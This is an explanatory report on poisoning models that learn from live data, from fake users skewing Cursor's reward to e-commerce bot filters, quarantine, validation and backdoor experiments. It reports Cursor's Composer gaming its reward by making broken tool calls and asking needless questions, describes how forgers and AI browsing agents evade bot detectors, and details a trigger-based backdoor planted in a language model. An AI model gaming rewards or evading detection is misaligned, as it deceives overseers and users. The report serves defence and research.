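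Users' reactions can now become training data within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the five-hour cycle in which Cursor trains its programming agent, Composer. RL is reinforcement learning, which changes a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if there are no significant regressions.

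An earlier account of Cursor's autocomplete model, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simple version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

If the model gains 0.75 for each accepted suggestion and loses 0.25 for each rejected one, it should show a suggestion only if users will accept it more than a quarter of the time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 real users accept a suggestion. The total reward is 150 − 200, or −50, so the model should learn to stop showing it. But 67 fake users who all accept it would make the total positive. To suppress a good suggestion that 300 of 1,000 real users accept, an attacker would need more than 200 fake rejections, because each rejection counts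 a third as much as an acceptance.

This example is simplified. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and other factors, and the model learns from many pieces of code at once. Cursor hasn't reported an attack of this kind by its users.

Cursor has reported cases in which its model, Composer, found flaws in the reward. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

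Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This argument assumes that users are honest. Fake users could reward bad code on purpose, and the company would have to rely on its tests to catch the resulting model's faults before release.

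Two of Cursor's plans could give each false response more influence. The company expects its agents to work on longer tasks, so users will respond less often and judge a whole result at once. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, each of which would learn from far fewer people. An outsider might find it harder to get an account at one of these organisations, but a dishonest employee would already have one.

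## Detecting fake customers as their events arrive

Forged orders, clicks and votes can change a model only if they reach its training data, and an event filter is the first chance to keep them out. When a visit begins, the shop sees only a network address, what the browser reports about itself and which page the visitor wants. Some filters judge a single request, while others need more evidence from several page views or several visitors.

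### Lists and rules

The simplest filters compare each request with a list of known bots or with fixed rules. *BOTracle* (Kadel, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for an online shop with about 40 million page visits a month. Its first stage flags visitors whose browser name belongs to an automation tool, whose requests come at suspiciously regular intervals, or whose browser window is less than 50 pixels wide or high. These rules are fast and seldom reject real customers. They wrongly flagged nine of the 7,630 requests that the researchers took to be human.

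A forger can get around all three rules by changing a few lines of code. Lists of network addresses are harder to avoid, but they can miss most fake traffic. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought visits to a purpose-built website from 20 sellers of fake traffic. A commercial list of suspicious addresses covered only 16% of the 507,080 requests. About 83% came from networks on public block lists, but real people use some of those networks too, so a shop that blocked them all would also lose customers.

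### Device and network traits

A browser reveals dozens of traits, such as its screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores. Together they form a fingerprint, and a filter can look for fingerprints typical of automation.

Venugopalan and colleagues ran two commercial filters of this kind on their website. DataDome caught 55% of the bought requests and BotD caught 47%, although both products advertise an accuracy of at least 99%. The results varied greatly between sellers. DataDome missed 3% of one seller's requests and 97% of another's, while BotD missed everything from three sellers and almost nothing from a fourth. A patient attacker can try several sellers and keep the one whose traffic gets through, so the overall detection rates overstate the protection against such an attacker.

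Forged traits often contradict each other. Visitors who claimed to use iPhones reported 83 different screen sizes, although iPhones have only 12. One seller promised visitors from Europe, and nearly all of their network addresses were European, but only 56% of the requests reported a European time zone. One device, which the researchers recognised by an identifier stored in its browser, kept changing the type of processor it reported.

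The researchers wrote rules to detect such contradictions, and adding them raised DataDome's recall from 55% to 77% and BotD's from 47% to 71%. But the rules can't catch a forger whose false traits are consistent with each other, and deleting the stored identifier makes it harder to compare one visit with the next. *AI Data Poisoning*, an article by Kasada, which sells bot protection, describes attackers who collect fingerprints and mouse movements from real people and replay them. Traits copied whole from a real device would contain no contradictions for the rules to detect.

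### Browsing behaviour

Behavioural filters analyse how visitors type, scroll, move the mouse and go from page to page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested this approach on AI browsing agents, which use a language model to operate a real browser. Seven agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum on a test website. The students moved the mouse continuously and typed at an uneven pace. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked on, and several agents pasted text instead of typing it.

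The researchers trained a classifier to sort visitors into eight groups, one for humans and one for each agent. They measured its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the classifier's answers for a group that are right) and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.82 using device traits alone and more than 0.99 using behaviour alone. On a task it hadn't seen in training, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but combining behaviour with device traits kept the score above 0.93. A shop that relied on behaviour alone might therefore have to retrain its filter after redesigning its checkout.

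Behaviour also takes time to observe. The combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and the behavioural one needed about three minutes. By then, a model that updates after every event would have learned from the first clicks.

Filters trained on older bots may not recognise AI agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), three filters that sorted visitors into humans and bots classified 30% to 39% of agents as human. A fourth caught every agent, but only through coincidental signs such as missing scroll events, which an agent's developers could probably add. Training a filter with agents as a third group fixed this problem. The filter still worked when agents replayed recorded human mouse movements, because their software triggered clicks differently from a real mouse.

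Some developers are already trying to hide their agents. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found stealth features in every open-source agent it examined, and the developers of two of them advertise that their agents can get past bot detection. One of these, Browser Use, was among the seven agents that Wang and colleagues could recognise, so its stealth features did not yet disguise its behaviour.

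The last stage of BOTracle analyzes a visitor's route through the shop rather than device data. It represents the route as a graph, with pages as points and the moves between them as lines, and feeds this to a neural network together with the time of each visit and the type of page. Kadel and colleagues argue that a bot can copy human browsing only by giving up its speed and endurance.

This argument works well for bots that copy a whole catalogue, but it is weaker for poisoning. In the earlier example, 49 visits were enough to put a new hat on a rain jacket's page. Even at five minutes per visit, one computer could finish them in about four hours.

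### Graphs that link visits

A filter that judges each visit separately can't detect that 49 ordinary-looking visits all included the same obscure hat. In *Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao, Xue and colleagues (2026) try to capture such patterns using only a shop's server logs.

Their detector links each session (one visit) to every page it opened. It first describes each session by simple facts, such as its length and request rate, and each page by facts such as its type and popularity. A neural network then combines each session's description with those of its pages, and each page's description with those of its sessions. After two rounds, a session's description also reflects other sessions that opened the same pages. A classifier uses this description to estimate the probability that the session is a bot.

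The researchers set the detector to reject about 1% of genuine sessions. It caught 90% of the bots, while a classifier that processed each session separately caught 75%. In one case, it found a group of bots mainly because they all used an outdated address in the shop's software.

To evade the detector, a bot can visit some popular pages as well. The researchers measured the effect with the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random bot a higher score than a random human. Changing two links per bot session lowered the AUC only from 0.971 to 0.958, but larger changes lowered it further. For sessions that visited only pages missing from the training data, the AUC was 0.889. The detector is therefore weaker on new products, where a few fakes do the most harm.

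The detector also needs about three page visits to judge a session reliably, so a fake customer who opens one page and leaves gives it little to use. It links sessions only through pages, and Zhao and colleagues suggest adding accounts and network addresses later. They acknowledge that coordinated sessions remain hard to detect when each looks harmless. Detectors of fake recommender profiles had the same trouble with coordinated groups.

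### Where the labels come from

Measuring recall requires knowing which events were fake. The source of that knowledge differs among the four studies in this table.

| Study | Treated as human | Treated as fake | Without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhamnani and colleagues (Botcha) | Visits by people who had bought something | Visits from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud servers, in testing only | 1.08 million of 1.18 million test visits |
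| Kadel and colleagues (BOTracle) | Requests from employees' accounts | Requests from cloud providers, plus those flagged by rules | 710,023 of 782,671 requests |
| Zhao and colleagues (graph) | Apparently all other visits | Visits caught by trap pages, and the researchers' own bots | None |
| Venugopalan and colleagues (bought traffic) | Students with a private link | Visits bought from 20 sellers | None |

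Dhamnani, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Botcha*, start from the problem that a shop can identify some humans but can't collect a representative sample of bots. Their filter learns from known humans and a much larger group of unlabelled visits. It relies on this rule, which applies to visits with the same characteristics:

probability of being human = share made by known buyers / share of human visits made by known buyers

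Suppose that, among visits with a certain pattern, known buyers account for 3% of all visits and 6% of human visits. Then half of the visits with that pattern are human. Nobody can observe the second share directly. The simplest method uses one average for everybody in its place, which makes people who rarely buy look like bots. If known buyers account for only 1.5% of visits by late-night browsers, dividing by an average of 6% gives a 25% probability that a visit is human, even if all these visitors are human.

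The best version of Botcha estimates the second share separately for different kinds of visit. It finds unlabelled visits that closely resemble those of known buyers, treats them as human and learns how the two groups differ. The researchers tested this version on public data by hiding some of the known labels. It raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.897 when the remaining labels came from a very unrepresentative group, but the simpler method did slightly better when they came from a random sample.

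On a week of data from a real shop, Botcha accepted 99% of visits by known buyers and 2.5% of visits from cloud servers. The researchers had set the threshold so that about 99% of known humans would pass, so the first figure mainly confirms that the threshold had a similar effect on new data. Botcha also accepted 82% of the unlabelled visits and rejected the other 190,000 or so, but it is not known how many of these decisions were correct.

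Botcha treats every visit by an identified buyer as human. A forger could exploit this by making one real purchase, so that all of the account's visits count as examples of human behaviour. Even if the forger returned the product, the filter could still learn to accept similar visits. Small paid orders can mislead a fraud detector in a similar way.

In its summary, BOTracle reports precision, recall and AUC of 98% or higher and better performance than Botcha, but its detailed results are more mixed. The model that uses only browsing routes reached 98.3% recall and 97.9% precision, but the model that uses device traits had a precision of 91.9%. The best version of Botcha had higher accuracy and AUC than either model.

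A larger problem is that these scores cover only the 9% of requests that have a label. A bot that nobody recognised has no label, so missing it doesn't lower the score. Suppose a fifth of the unlabelled requests came from bots that BOTracle missed. That would be about 142,000 fake requests, more than twice the number of labelled ones, and BOTracle's true recall would be about 31% instead of the published 98%.

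The labelled bots were probably also easier than average to detect. They came mostly from cloud servers, while a careful forger can use home internet connections. BOTracle's device model relied most on the height and width of the browser window, which any bot can fake. These traits may have mattered so much partly because one of the labelling rules had already marked visitors with tiny windows as bots.

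In the graph study, a bot that escaped the traps presumably counted as human, so catching the bot would worsen the detector's score and missing it would improve the score. A link to a trap page would also identify a visitor as a bot, and the researchers don't mention removing the trap pages from the graph. Buying fake traffic and sending it to a secret address avoids both problems, because every request there comes from a known seller. This probably helps explain why the test with bought traffic produced the lowest recall.

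### How many fakes remain

Let b be the share of events that are fake, r the filter's recall and f its false-positive rate. After filtering, the share of fakes is:

b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose 41% of events are fake, the reported share of bad bots in retail traffic, and the filter wrongly rejects 2% of genuine events. Of 1,000 events, 410 are fake and 590 are genuine. A filter that catches 98% of fakes lets through about 8 of them along with 578 genuine events, so 1.4% of the remaining data is fake. If it catches 80%, 82 fakes get through and make up 12.4% of the remaining data. If it catches 55%, as DataDome did on bought traffic, the share is 24%.

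This calculation assumes that all other traffic is genuine and that fakes are as common among recorded events as bad bots are in traffic. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

An average for the whole shop can hide a badly affected product. If a product gets ten real views and 500 fake ones, a filter with 98% recall leaves ten of the fake ones, so half of the product's remaining views are fake.

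A filter also raises the forger's costs. If it catches 98% of fakes at random, a forger needs 50 attempts on average for each one that gets through. At the prices in the earlier example, this raises the cost of a successful fake page view from a hundredth of a cent to half a cent, which is still almost nothing, and the cost of a successful fake purchase from $11 to $550. The filter therefore protects a model trained on purchases much better than one trained on views. But this holds only if the misses are random, because a forger who has found a way past the filter pays the original price.

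### Genuine customers who look like bots

The formula is a poor measure of how much real customer data a filter rejects. If the filter with 98% recall rejected 10% of genuine events instead of 2%, the share of fakes would rise only from 1.4% to 1.5%, but the shop would lose five times as much real data.

Filtering also rejects some groups of customers more often than others. The rules against contradictory traits flagged about 3% of the requests from students, but all of the requests from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location. Botcha's simplest method would tend to reject people who browse without buying.

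A filter with a low overall false-positive rate can therefore still badly distort the sales data for some products. Suppose 5% of a shop's customers use privacy tools, and the filter rejects 30% of their orders and 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is only 2%. But if the shop sells 100 laptop privacy screens a day, 60 of them to people with privacy tools, the filtered data would show about 82 sales, and a forecast trained on them would be 18% too low. The shop could then sell out and lose even more information about demand.

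A filter can even appear to improve results by removing such people. In *Beyond Bot Labels*, Kim, Seo and Jeong (2026) studied bots that slow down online shops. A shop keeps copies of recently requested pages in a cache to deliver them quickly, and bots that open thousands of obscure pages push out the ones shoppers want. One simple filter kept visitors who opened rare pages out of the cache. The share of requests the cache could answer then rose by 4.27 percentage points for the remaining shoppers, far more than with any other method.

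But the filter had also removed 28% of the genuine shoppers. Before filtering, the cache had answered only 9% of their requests, compared with 85% for the others. Most of the improvement probably came from no longer counting the removed shoppers. A sales forecast could similarly look more accurate if a filter removed the customers whose purchases were hardest to predict.

### Orders placed by shopping agents

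Most of these filters test whether a visitor is human. That was a reasonable substitute for testing whether the demand was real, but AI shopping agents have made it a poor one. If someone tells an agent to buy a rain jacket and pays for it, the demand is real, so the shop should count the order even though software placed it.

Existing rules label such an order inconsistently. ChatGPT Agent and Manus, two of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, run on cloud servers, so BOTracle's rule would label their visits as bots. Botcha's training rule would label any of those visits that ended in a purchase as human.

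The agent's other events are harder to interpret. Suppose it opens the pages of 40 jackets, compares them and buys one. The order reflects demand as much as any other order does, but the other 39 page views don't show that a person was interested in those jackets. A shop could keep the order in its training data and give the views less weight, but only if it can tell that an agent made them.

Blocking agents mainly affects the honest ones. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, only Manus failed to complete its tasks, probably because it identifies itself. Wrongly blocked agents can also be hard to notice. *Agentenhandel-Lücke* (2026), an article in the German trade publication etailment, points out that they appear only as abandoned carts, not in fraud statistics, and advises shops to measure agent traffic separately.

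### What a signed request proves

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets agents identify themselves. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it works. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one at a web address it controls. The agent signs its requests with the other key, which is kept secret. The shop fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. Unlike a browser's name, which anyone can copy, a valid new signature requires the secret key.

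According to the current draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the signature shows only that somebody with a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address.

If a signature covers only the shop's domain name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it at that shop until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. If somebody steals a key, the operator can remove it from the published list, but a shop may keep accepting the key until the shop refreshes its copy of the list.

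The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted the proposal as a working-group draft on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same foundation. Google signs only some of its agents' requests. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*, Google advises websites to keep relying mainly on network addresses and similar checks.

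Signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as not taking part. One of them is Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Amazon is suing Perplexity, and according to Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*, Amazon's core complaint is that Comet presents itself as ordinary Chrome. Other agents work inside a customer's own browser or app, and Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that a shop may be unable to tell them from the customer. Human customers don't sign their requests either. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that an order is fake.

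A valid signature helps a shop count agent traffic separately and trace a sudden surge to one service, but it isn't evidence of real demand. A forger could open 100 accounts with a reputable service, and every fake order from them would carry a valid signature.

Some companies are working on credentials that also identify the customer. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes a system from the Japanese company Dai Nippon Printing that shows whom an agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. This would make it harder for one forger to pose as 100 customers, but it wouldn't stop a real, identified person from ordering a jacket they plan to return.

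### Ranking visits by the harm they do

Kim and colleagues propose ranking visits by the damage they cause rather than trying to identify bots. Their method replays a shop's log in order. When a genuine shopper requests a page that is no longer in the cache, the method attributes the loss to the visit that pushed the page out. To check these attributions, the researchers replayed the log without each of 539 visits in turn. The visits assigned the largest losses were mostly those whose removal helped shoppers the most.

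In six months of data from a Polish shop, 1% of visits caused 49% of the harm, and about half of that harm came from visits that didn't identify themselves as bots. The researchers trained a model to predict a visit's harm from its behaviour and kept the worst visits out of the cache. Excluding these 3,551 visits achieved 93% of the improvement that came from excluding the 166,622 visits by self-declared bots.

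Better bot detection, by contrast, hardly helped the cache. Cleaning the training data of a separate bot detector raised its AUC on artificial bots from 0.77 to 0.92, but the improvement in the cache changed by only 0.02 percentage points. All these results come from completed visits, and the researchers didn't test attackers who adapt.

The idea is harder to apply to poisoned models. A shop could estimate how much each visit changes a forecast or ranking and check the most influential visits first. That would be useful for a product with little data, where a few visits decide its position. But real visits can be as influential as fake ones. In the grocer's forecast, every order for a loaf adds 0.2 to the next day's figure, whether or not the customer intends to keep it. If fake customers each ordered one loaf, their orders would rank no higher than real orders for one loaf, so the grocer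 would need other evidence to tell them apart.

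## Holding back and checking live data before training

An event filter has to check an order before anyone knows whether the customer will pay for it. A shop that doesn't need to learn from every event immediately can wait and look for fakes that the filter missed. It can quarantine new events, check them, train a new model on those that pass and test that model before customers see its results. Each of these steps stops only some attacks.

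### A log that nobody can rewrite

The shop should first store every event exactly as it arrived, including those the filter rejected. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a cryptographically signed log that people can only add to. Anyone who corrects a record adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place. Software verifies the database's certificate before a training run, and if the check fails, engineers should abort the run and audit the database.

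Such a log stops an insider from rewriting past sales without being noticed, which is what the attacker in Naveiro's supermarket experiment would have to do. It doesn't stop fake customers, because their orders are already false when the shop signs them, and a signature shows only that a record hasn't changed since then.

The log is still useful for finding fake customers later. In F-Secure's example, a fraudster pays late and the shop changes the order's label from fraudulent to legitimate. If the shop keeps both labels instead of overwriting the old one, an investigator can search for groups of accounts whose orders were relabeled in the same way.

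### Waiting until an order is settled

Next, the shop keeps each order out of the training data until it knows whether the customer has paid, cancelled or returned the product. Suppose customers can cancel a jacket order for free within seven days, and the shop normally sells 20 jackets a day. On June 1 it receives 60 orders. Twenty are real, 30 come from fake customers who will cancel within the week, and ten are fake orders that a seller pays for in order to promote the jacket.

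With the online average described earlier and a learning rate of 0.1, a shop that counts orders on arrival raises its estimate the next day to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24. A shop that trains only on data eight days old uses the June 1 orders on June 9. By then the 30 cancelled orders no longer count, and the estimate rises to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21. The ten paid fakes cause all of the remaining error. They cost the seller $110, at the earlier example's $11 per secret purchase, while the 30 cancelled orders cost almost nothing.

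The wait before training has to be longer than the period in which a customer can cheaply undo an order. If customers can return a jacket for two weeks, a fake customer can buy one and return it for a refund after the eighth day. The shop would need to wait at least 15 days to catch this. It should still count orders that it cancelled because it ran out of stock, since those customers did want the product.

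Waiting helps less with events that have no later outcome, such as page views, which are never paid for or returned. The shop could count only the views of people who went on to buy something, but it would then lose most of its data on new products. A delay also cannot recover the sales that fake customers prevented by holding stock in their carts.

A delay does make it harder for attackers to adjust their tactics. Bursztein advises companies to give attackers as little feedback as possible and to give it late. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the group of agents checked its recommendations after each round and changed its tactics. If a shop trained on eight-day-old events, the group would wait more than a week to find out whether a tactic had worked.

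The NSA guidance suggests that websites publishing regular snapshots of text written by the public randomise the order in which they copy pages, or freeze edits until reviewers have checked them. An attacker then has to keep control of the content for longer. A shop could also vary its wait before training at random between eight and 14 days. A burst of fakes meant to distort one seasonal stock order might then arrive too early or too late.

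### What a week's delay costs

Suppose the grocer from the earlier examples also trained on data eight days old, while real demand for bread grew by one loaf a day. Simple exponential smoothing lags behind a steady trend by the daily growth divided by α, so with α = 0.2 the forecast is five loaves too low even when it includes yesterday's orders. Another week of delay adds seven loaves to the shortfall, bringing it to 12.

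With the same costs as before ($4 for each loaf short and $1 for each left over), the delay raises the grocer's expected cost from about $28.90 to $33.80 a day, an increase of about $4.90 a day while demand keeps growing at this rate. If demand were falling by a loaf a day, the delay would cost about $3.40 a day, and if demand were steady, it would cost nothing on average.

Ten fake orders a day cost this grocer about $3 a day in the long run, and fifty cost about $39. While demand is growing, an eight-day wait therefore loses money against the smaller attack but saves money against the larger one. But bread orders are settled at delivery, so waiting one day would remove the cancelled fakes at much lower cost.

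Recommenders lose value much faster when their data is held back. If delays of more than five minutes reduce engagement, as Yu and colleagues reported, an eight-day quarantine would defeat their purpose. Cursor's five-hour training cycle also leaves no time to find out whether a programmer still wants the accepted code a week later.

As a compromise, if 90% of jacket orders normally stand, the shop can count each new order as 0.9 of a sale and correct the figure when it knows the outcome. On June 2 the estimate would be 23.4, and it would fall to 21 once the shop recalculated with the settled orders. This keeps the forecast current, but fake orders that are later cancelled still affect it for a week. The method suits a product that the shop restocks every few days better than one it orders once a season.

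### Checking format and distribution

When the events leave the waiting area, software can check whether they look usable. Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues presented Amazon's open-source library for this in *Deequ* in 2018. Engineers write their expectations of the data as what the researchers call unit tests, and the library runs these on each new dataset. In an example about film trailers, every record must have a film identifier, every trailer must last between 30 and 300 seconds, and the mix of genres must resemble the mix in the training data. If a test fails, the system can quarantine the data and notify an engineer.

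*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar system that Google built. It compares each record with a schema that lists every field's type and loose limits on its values. It can also measure how much the distribution of a field's values has changed.

These checks stop clumsy forgeries, such as purchases sent straight to an analytics service without a valid product code. They also catch accidental errors that would damage the model just as much. A competent forger can easily pass them by sending events through the shop's own pages, where the shop's code fills in every field correctly.

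Distribution checks can also stop large bursts. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, which describes a validation system at Meta, give a simple rule:

accepted range = average of the last seven days ± z × their standard deviation

For a grocer with an average of 100 orders a day and a standard deviation of 20, setting z to 3 gives a range from 40 to 160. A day with 100 real orders and 100 fake ones falls outside this range, but a day with 100 real orders and ten fake ones doesn't. A successful promotion that brings in 180 real orders also falls outside it. To reduce such false alarms, Meta's system compares each day with several individual past days, so it can match a Monday with earlier Mondays.

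False alarms matter because they lead people to ignore alerts. Meta originally notified engineers when the share of filled-in values in a field dropped by more than 30%, but so many alerts were wrong that the engineers silenced them. A newer method, which groups related fields and watches each group, made alerts on Instagram data 2.1 times as precise as those from an earlier technique. But Shankar and colleagues designed it to catch engineering bugs, such as a release of the Facebook app in which the sound doesn't work, rather than fake customers who deliberately keep their data within the accepted range.

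The NSA guidance says that slow changes in a model's behaviour are more likely to come from drift, and abrupt ones from an attack. That is a reasonable way to decide which alarm to investigate first, but it would be a dangerous rule for accepting data, because gradual attacks on forecasts can escape monitors.

### Limits on accounts, devices and networks

Even well-formed events shouldn't all count in full if they come from the same source. Bursztein advises never letting a small group of users or network addresses supply a large fraction of the training data. A company can limit the number of examples from each user or give each further example less weight. If each vote from an account counts half as much as the one before, the account's total influence can never exceed that of two full votes.

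If the system counts at most k events per account, F fake accounts can add at most k × F events. At a limit of five, an account that opens a product page 500 times adds only five views, and an attacker who wants 500 counted views has to run 100 accounts. At a limit of ten votes per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to cast the 200 false votes in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

Coordinated fake accounts can still get through a per-account limit if each acts only once. In the earlier example, 1,000 accounts each voted "not spam" once, so a limit of one vote per account would have changed nothing. Limits per device or network address help when the attacker runs many accounts from a few of them. If 49 accounts visit the new hat's page from seven devices and each device counts only once, the 49 visits count as seven. But an attacker can avoid a limit on network addresses by renting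 home internet connections, and students in one building who share an address may lose most of their influence.

Limits on each account's influence suit some models better than others. A spam filter loses little if one busy user's hundredth vote counts for almost nothing. But if a café buys 30 of the grocer's 100 loaves every day and the grocer counts at most five per account, the forecast settles 25 loaves too low, and the grocer runs short on about two days in three instead of one in five. The grocer could set a higher limit for customers who have paid for months, but that would give attackers a reason to hijack old accounts or open new ones well in advance.

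### A candidate model and its tests

The shop can now train a candidate model on the accepted data while the current model keeps serving customers. It then needs to know how much the two models differ, and Bursztein suggests three ways to find out. In a dark launch, both models process the same live traffic, but customers see only the current model's output. An A/B test shows the candidate's output to some customers, and a backtest runs the candidate on past data.

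A dark launch works well for finding sudden targeted changes if the shop looks at individual products. If a metal hose clamp moves from outside the top 50 to first place on the list for everyone who viewed a caliper, an employee can check which accounts caused the change.

A slow attack can go undetected if a shop compares each candidate model only with the previous one, so the shop should also compare it with an older version. Ten fake bread orders a day never raise the grocer's forecast by more than two loaves from one day to the next. If the grocer investigates changes of more than five loaves, a daily comparison misses the attack, but a comparison with the model from seven days earlier shows a rise of 7.9 loaves. A real rise in demand would look the same, so the grocer would still need to investigate the cause.

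Testing a model's accuracy on recent data may not reveal poisoning. In Meta's pipelines, each newly trained model has to perform well on a small set of recent examples kept out of its training data. Shankar and colleagues warn that if the training data is corrupted, these examples probably are too, so a bad model can pass. Suppose the grocer's records show average demand of 110 loaves a day last week, including ten fake purchases a day that somebody paid for. A poisoned model that forecasts 110 would match the records on average, while an unpoisoned model that forecasts 100 would seem ten loaves too low. A/B tests can also be misleading, because fake customers can click on whatever the poisoned model shows them.

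A reference set avoids this problem because it doesn't come from the latest traffic. Bursztein calls it a golden dataset and recommends including known attacks and representative normal content. For a spam filter, staff can label the emails by hand. The right answers for a demand forecast change over time, but the shop might compare the forecast with sales in its physical stores, where fake online customers can't easily buy anything.

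The reference set stops an attack only if it includes an input for which the attack changes the system's output. To catch the insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, for example, it would have to include a few requests for code that connects to a website. If an attack affects one in 10,000 possible inputs, a reference set of 1,000 inputs chosen at random has only about a 10% chance of including an affected one. The set also can't cover products that didn't exist when staff compiled it, and new products are the easiest to poison.

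If the candidate passes, the shop can release it to a small share of customers. This limits the damage from obvious failures, but a small trial reveals little in a day. If 1% of 50,000 daily visitors see the new model and 3% normally buy, the shop expects 15 purchases, give or take about four. A drop to 12 would look normal, even though it is a fifth fewer sales. Over a week, the shop would expect 105 purchases, and the same one-fifth drop, to 84, would be hard to explain by chance. The trial could still miss a single misplaced product.

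### Quiet preparation for one bad update

These tests assume that a model that works well today will still work after the next ordinary update. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can break this assumption. The attack first changes the model without noticeably reducing its accuracy, then uses a single "trigger batch" of data to make the accuracy suddenly collapse.

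Most neural networks learn by following gradients. The gradient of a batch gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase the model's error on that batch, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. For a small step, the effect on the model's error in a test is approximately:

change in test error ≈ −β × (gradient on the test data · gradient on the batch)

Here β is the learning rate, and the dot is a product that is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. For unpoisoned data the gradients usually align, so learning from a batch also reduces the test error. During preparation, the attacker makes small changes to the training data that push the model towards a state where the product is negative for the trigger batch. Updating on that batch then makes the model worse.

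The researchers tested this on a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Without preparation, training on one ordinary batch raised its accuracy from 83.4% to 84.1%. After the preparation, an ordinary batch lowered it from 80.9% to 76.9%. In the strongest version of the attack, a poisoned trigger batch lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 69.4% in one update. Without the preparation, the same poisoned batch lowered it by only about three points.

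The drop from 82.1% to 27.7% highlighted in the paper's introduction comes from a simulation of federated learning. Participants in federated learning send changes to the model itself, which fake customers can't do. Even in the milder experiments, the attacker could see the model's parameters after each update and alter examples other people had supplied. In the strongest version, the attacker altered every example during the preparation. When it altered only a tenth of each batch, the final drop was about six points.

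This attack is most dangerous to a system that updates the model customers are using, because it does its damage before a monitor can react. A shop that trains a separate candidate model would see the drop before release. But if it discarded only the failed candidate, it would return to a model the attack had already prepared, and the next batch might cause another collapse. It would need to go back to a version from before the preparation. Retraining from scratch in random order might also disrupt the attack, which depends on the sequence of updates, although Pang and colleagues didn't test this.

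### Poison that clean data activates

Another way to check suspicious data is to train a small model on that data alone and see whether anything goes wrong. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where this test would give the wrong answer. They studied backdoors, which are behaviours a model shows only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

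In their main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 training examples contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

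The researchers suggest that the model couldn't tell from the poisoned lists alone whether the German habit belonged with the name or with the task of continuing numbers. It linked the habit to the task, so nothing happened in ordinary conversation. The clean lists showed the same task without the habit, which left the name as the explanation. They express this in a simplified statistical model:

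strength of the backdoor = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × N))

P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. a describes how strongly training resists changes linked to the task, and c does the same for changes linked to the trigger. If we set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76.

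The effect isn't limited to language models. In another experiment, the researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. A small image classifier trained on this data misread 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so more data alone didn't cause the increase.

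This conflicts with common advice, such as the NSA guidance's recommendation to add clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. That may work when the extra data is unrelated, since replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German answers. But a shop's honest data usually comes from the same task as the fake data. If fake customers vote only on reviews that mention a particular brand, the votes on all other reviews could provide the missing contrast.

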